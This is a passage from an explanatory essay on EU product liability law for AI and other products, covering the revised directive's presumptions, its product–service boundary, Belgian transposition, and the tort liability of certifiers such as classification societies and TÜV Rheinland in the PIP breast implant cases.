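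The old rules will also matter for years, because a car sold in November 2026 remains subject to them and its producer can face claims until November 2036. A substantial update might bring such a car under the new rules, since a recital treats the modified product as made available or put into service at the time of the update. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether that is enough for the new rules to apply.

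### Proving the defect and the cause

Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence on much the same terms as the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have, but for all products, not only high-risk AI systems. Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but adds several rebuttable presumptions. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer disobeys a disclosure order, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect.

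A patient whose tumour a diagnostic program missed probably could not rely on an obvious malfunction, as the cyclist in Ghent could, because even good doctors miss some tumours. For such cases, Article 10(4) allows the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if proving them is excessively difficult despite the disclosure of evidence, particularly because of technical complexity. According to a recital, the claimant can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The claimant must still show that the defect, the causal link or both, whichever the court is asked to presume, are likely. The 2022 proposal also required proof that the product had contributed to the damage, but the adopted text does not list this as a separate condition.

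This is probably the directive's greatest help to victims of opaque systems, but how much it helps depends on what judges accept as "excessive" and "likely", and the manufacturer can contest both. In *New product liability in the Age of AI*, de Boiscuille (2026) considers the reform only partly suited to the problems of evidence in the digital age and describes it as an updated version of the old regime.

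### Where does a product end and a service begin?

In their 2023 evaluation, De Bruyne and colleagues welcomed the Commission's two liability proposals but criticised unclear terms, the position of claimants and the proposals' uncertain relationship with other EU initiatives. Their more fundamental objection was that using the revised product directive to capture all liability issues with AI systems loosens its connection to the idea of a "product".

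The adopted directive has not removed this difficulty. Software that a customer uses through a subscription is a product, but a service that a company provides with the help of software is not. The European Law Institute suggests courts ask who chooses the software, who decides when to run it, who enters the data and who checks the result. Under this test, a companion chatbot is a product because its users do these things themselves. If a taxi company buys self-driving cars, the cars are products and an injured passenger can sue their manufacturer, but the taxi company itself provides a service.

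It is also difficult to decide when product liability covers wrong information. In one of the Institute's examples, a social media platform displays a home remedy for a skin disease, and a typing error has turned eight minutes of treatment into eight hours. Product liability does not apply, because the platform only shows what someone wrote. It would apply if the platform's own AI system generated the same wrong instruction, because the injury would then come from the way the software functions. Wagner, by contrast, would exclude a smartphone app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms, because bad advice is only information. The Institute treats an app that wrongly reassures someone about a photograph of skin cancer as a product. These positions are hard to reconcile if the mushroom app also analyses photographs.

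Wagner partly answers the objection by De Bruyne and colleagues, since the directive could be coherent if its unifying principle is control rather than the idea of a product. But then it is hard to explain why the directive excludes services, since a company that runs a fleet of self-driving taxis may have considerable control over their safety. Wagner regards the restriction to products as a constraint on the reform and thinks a separate directive on services may be worth reconsidering.

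### Which harms are not covered

Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes psychological harm if it is medically recognised, so a chatbot user who develops depression may have a claim, but one who only feels anxious may not. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Wagner sees no good reason to treat businesses worse than consumers here.

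The European Law Institute points out that discrimination and manipulation by AI systems will often cause no damage of these kinds. Someone who loses savings because of faulty investment software has suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover. It also does not cover a data leak if the data remain intact. These victims have to rely on contracts, other legislation or national rules on fault.

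The Product Liability Directive covers some cases that the AI Liability Directive would have left out. A driver who crashes because the car wrongly indicated that the road was not frozen can claim against the manufacturer, even though a human made the final decision. The driver may still have trouble proving causation, which remains largely a matter of national law.

### Has Belgium transposed the directive?

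Belgium's existing product liability rules are in Articles 6.41 to 6.55 of the Civil Code, according to *The new Product Liability Directive*, a guide by the Belgian law firm ALTIUS. On 18 July 2026, the government approved a preliminary draft bill to amend them. The official announcement, *Transposition de la directive européenne* (SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre, 2026), describes the bill as a partial transposition. The bill would also add an article to the Judicial Code, next to the existing rules on producing documents in court.

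Maistriaux, Vandenbussche and Hambückers (2026) reported in *Belgium moves to transpose new Product Liability Directive* on 13 August that the draft was with the Council of State, which advises on legislation, and had not yet gone to parliament. They saw no indication then that Belgium would miss the 9 December deadline, although Germany and the Netherlands already had bills before their parliaments.

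If Belgium is late in transposing the directive, a victim cannot invoke it directly against a private manufacturer, because directives bind member states, not private parties. Belgian judges would have to interpret the existing rules in line with the directive as far as their wording allows. That could be difficult for an app or a chatbot as long as Belgian law defines a product as a tangible good.

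## Should bodies that certify AI systems be liable when the systems cause harm?

If a manufacturer has no money, a victim with a good claim against it recovers nothing and may turn to the organisation that checked the product before it went on sale. De Bruyne studied whether such organisations should pay before he studied self-driving cars. The question matters for AI because EU law requires an outside check for some AI systems.

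### Why people rely on certificates

A third-party certifier gives people information that they could not easily obtain themselves. De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* (2019) describes how this works in shipping. Classification societies such as Lloyd's Register write technical rules for a ship's hull and structure, and certify ships that follow them. Insurers, cargo owners and charterers rely on the certificate instead of inspecting the ship. Similarly, credit rating agencies judge for investors how likely a borrower is to repay. Patients depend on "notified bodies", which EU states designate to assess products such as medical devices.

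*Third-Party Certifiers* (De Bruyne, 2019), the book based on De Bruyne's doctorate, compares certification in several European countries, Australia and the United States. According to the publisher, inaccurate certification was a major factor in the 2008 financial crisis. According to its subtitle, the doctorate aimed to find legal mechanisms that make certification more accurate and reliable.

Certifiers are paid by the companies they assess, but De Bruyne does not think this conflict of interest necessarily makes certificates unreliable. A shipowner pays the society that inspects its ship, and can move to a more lenient society if it dislikes the result. He cites research on credit ratings which found that payment by the borrower alone did not make ratings unreliable, and points out that the largest societies do not depend on any one shipowner. Bureau Veritas, for example, had 400,000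 clients across its businesses. This is less reassuring for a small certifier with a few large customers, and the early market for assessing AI could well consist of such certifiers.

Since removing the conflict might not improve certificates, De Bruyne emphasizes liability more. Suppose an extra day of inspection costs €2,000 per ship and would prevent one €1 million loss for every hundred ships, or €10,000 per ship on average. If others bear the loss, the certifier has little financial reason to spend the €2,000 unless it is liable for careless inspections.

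De Bruyne acknowledges studies in which liability did not change behaviour as this theory predicts. He expects it to work better on certifiers than on drivers, because certifiers are businesses that can calculate the risk of liability, while drivers avoid crashes mainly out of fear for their own safety. He also cites a study by Zabinski and Black, who found that hospitals had more preventable accidents after American states capped damages for malpractice. The study is good evidence that liability can make professionals more careful, but we can infer little from it about how strongly certifiers would react. *Tort liability of private safety auditors in global value chains* adds the condition that the threat of liability must be credible, and De Bruyne found that it often is not credible for classification societies.

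### What stands in the way of a claim

A certifier's client can claim under its contract, but everyone else normally has to claim in tort, where the rules differ by country. A 2009 EU directive covers some claims against classification societies, which certify ships. It lets the state where a ship is registered recover compensation it had to pay because of a society's mistakes, but it does not cover the society's liability to shipowners or third parties.

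In England, a third party must first show that the certifier owed them a duty of care. *Classification Societies, Cargo Owners and the Basis of Tort Liability* describes the leading case, which concerned a ship called the *Nicholas H*. A surveyor carelessly certified the ship as seaworthy after emergency repairs, and it soon sank with its cargo. The cargo owner settled with the shipowner, whose liability was limited by contract to $500,000, and claimed the rest of its loss from the classification society. The House of Lords rejected the claim because it thought a duty of care would be unfair to non-profit bodies that work for safety at sea, would add another layer of insurance and would invite many more claims.

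The Dutch claim over the *Linda* failed for a different reason. A year after a society had certified the vessel, corroded plates in its bottom gave way, and it capsized and damaged a dredging installation. In 2004, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the inspection rules served public safety and did not protect the installation's owner against this kind of loss.

These cases concerned cargo and equipment, so they may have little bearing on a claim by a cyclist with a broken leg. De Bruyne points to *Perrett v Collins*, in which an English court set such policy arguments aside in a claim against a private body that performed aviation safety tasks for the state. He thinks a classification society would be more likely to owe a duty to injured passengers or crew.

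A further obstacle is that classification societies also issue compulsory safety certificates on behalf of flag states, and some have invoked those states' immunity from foreign courts. An American appeal court accepted this defence for compulsory certificates in 1993. In 2012, a court in Genoa went further in a case against the Italian society RINA over a ferry that sank in the Red Sea. It considered the distinction between a society's public and private certificates arbitrary, since a ship needs both to sail.

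Other claimants later raised the question again in a Genoa court. According to Conflict of Laws, a blog on private international law, they argued that a society applying fixed technical rules takes no political decisions for a state. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that immunity does not prevent such a case if the society did not exercise public powers. The judgment came after De Bruyne's article and makes immunity less of an obstacle. A body that checks AI systems against technical requirements would probably find it hard to claim immunity.

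De Bruyne suggests three measures for the short term: reversing the burden of proof so that certifiers must show they were not negligent, restricting their immunity by law, and having other experts review their work. In the longer term, flag states could pay for the ship inspections they require, or classification societies could be made to choose between public and private work. For AI, reversing the burden of proof looks the most useful to victims, because the certifier holds the records of what it tested.

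### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. PIP needed an audit of its quality system to sell the implants in the EU, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had carried it out. The fraud came to light in 2010 and PIP became insolvent, so patients sought compensation from TÜV.

In *Liability in the Medical Sector*, De Bruyne and Vanleenhove (2016) examined the case after French and German courts had rejected patients' claims but before the Court of Justice had ruled. Much depended on where a patient sued. Outside the certifier's home country, jurisdiction is based on where the harmful event or the damage occurred, and both places are hard to identify when a German company audits a French factory whose implants a surgeon uses in a third country. They nevertheless concluded that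 the threat of liability seemed the most effective way to ensure reliable certificates.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had inspected delivery notes and invoices. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of TÜV. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations.

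The Court also held that the purpose of involving notified bodies is to protect the end users of medical devices. This matters because the Dutch claim over the *Linda* had failed on that point. But the Court left the conditions for liability to national law, as long as national courts treat these claims no worse than similar domestic ones and do not make them practically impossible or excessively difficult. *The European Court of Justice's judgment in the PIP breast implant case* (De Bruyne and Vanleenhove, 2020) uses the ruling to discuss the liability of notified bodies.

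That left much open, and French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the judgment, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women. The judges thought TÜV should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between how much authorised gel PIP bought and how many implants it made. According to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023), the Aix court later awarded thirteen victims an average of €16,555.

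In May 2023, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), held that when there are signs that a device does not comply, a notified body must check the devices or the manufacturer's purchasing records, or visit without warning. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* says the rulings definitively confirmed TÜV Rheinland's liability. The company's own statement, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), emphasises how differently the appeal courts had decided.

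One of these rulings limits TÜV's potential liability by date. An appeal court had blamed TÜV for PIP's use of the EU safety mark from April 2001 until March 2010. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory, because the appeal court had also held that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed it during an audit in November 2004. A woman who received implants in 2003 may therefore be unable to blame her injury on TÜV's failure to notice the fraud in that audit.

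German courts were slower to help patients. *Regulating Certification Bodies in the Field of Medical Devices* uses this contrast to show the effects of differences in tort law between member states. Schmitt lost in June 2017 because the lower court had found no signs that should have prompted TÜV to investigate further. In another PIP case in 2020, Germany's highest civil court accepted that the rules on notified bodies protect patients and can support a claim.

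### Which AI systems need an outside assessment

In the lecture on regulating AI, De Bruyne said that trustworthy AI needs certification, "but how and who?" De Bruyne's later chapter, *Third-party certification and artificial intelligence* (2023), considers certification in light of the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The proposal, *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021), defined conformity assessment as verifying that an AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Neither the proposal nor the Act as adopted reserves this task for outside bodies. In most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system.

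A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, marking exams or scoring borrowers checks its own documentation and quality management, and declares that the system complies. No certifier is involved, so a rejected applicant cannot sue one. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, wanted outside assessment for every high-risk system. The Commission can require it for more of the listed uses, but the Act does not oblige it to.

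Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the exception on the list. Their provider may choose self-assessment if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

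Different rules apply to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. *Guidance on Classification and Conformity Assessments for High-Risk AI Systems* explains that such a system counts as high-risk if that legislation requires an outside assessment. A program that looks for tumours in scans will usually need a notified body under the medical device rules, and the same body can check the AI Act's requirements. The Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle-approval law, under which a national authority approves each model before sale, often relying on tests by a designated technical service. The cyclist in Ghent would have to ask whether that authority or service had been careless.

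The Act originally set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU has since postponed these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. As of December 2026, no provider has to put a high-risk system through the Act's assessment, although a diagnostic program must still pass the medical device assessment.

The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess. They must also carry liability insurance, unless the state bears the liability. But the Act has no rule on when an injured person can claim against them. A court could follow *Schmitt* and hold that notified bodies' role is to protect the people a system affects, since the Act's stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. National law would still set the conditions for liability.

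### Would liability do more harm than good?

The House of Lords feared a flood of claims, and that fear is partly justified for certified AI. One careless certificate for a widely used diagnostic program could affect patients in every hospital that runs it. PIP also involved thousands of claimants, but the French courts limited the certifier's duty, requiring TÜV to investigate when there were signs of trouble but not to guarantee every implant. De Bruyne does not answer the floodgates argument directly, but *Perrett v Collins* suggests that courts could also limit liability by accepting claims for personal injury more readily than claims for financial loss.

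Warning signs will be harder to define for an AI system than for PIP's implants. TÜV could have compared the amount of gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made. A notified body might see good test results from a program that later fails on scans from a different type of machine. If the notified body ignores complaints or incident reports it receives, the case resembles PIP. If it had no warning, a victim would have to show that a careful assessor would have run a test that exposed the problem, and there may be little agreement yet on which tests a careful assessor should run.

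Certificates would also become more expensive. De Bruyne's economic argument can justify the higher price, as with the extra day of inspection that costs €2,000 and saves €10,000. But if courts blame certifiers for failures that no reasonable inspection would have found, the price could rise without any gain in safety. Under the AI Act, a provider of biometric systems that has applied the standards can also assess itself instead of paying for an expensive notified body. Liability might therefore lead more providers to assess themselves, leaving fewer but more reliable certificates. Requiring outside assessment for all these systems would remove that option.

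The hardest objection to answer is probably that the certifier plays only a small part in the harm. The manufacturer, PIP, chose the silicone and committed the fraud. But Belgian law treats every necessary condition of a harm as a cause, so the certifier's small part does not by itself excuse it. If careful certification would have prevented the patient's injury, the certifier may owe full compensation and then have to recover what it can from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is insolvent, a careless certifier is left paying for a fraud it did not commit.

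A legislator could limit the certifier's liability to a share of the loss, but the victim would then bear the rest. De Bruyne's deterrence argument does not settle whether partial or full liability is fairer, because it requires only enough liability to make careful inspection worth the cost, and a partial share might achieve that. The case for full compensation rests more on the victim's position, since a patient cannot check the manufacturer and the certifier took payment to do so.
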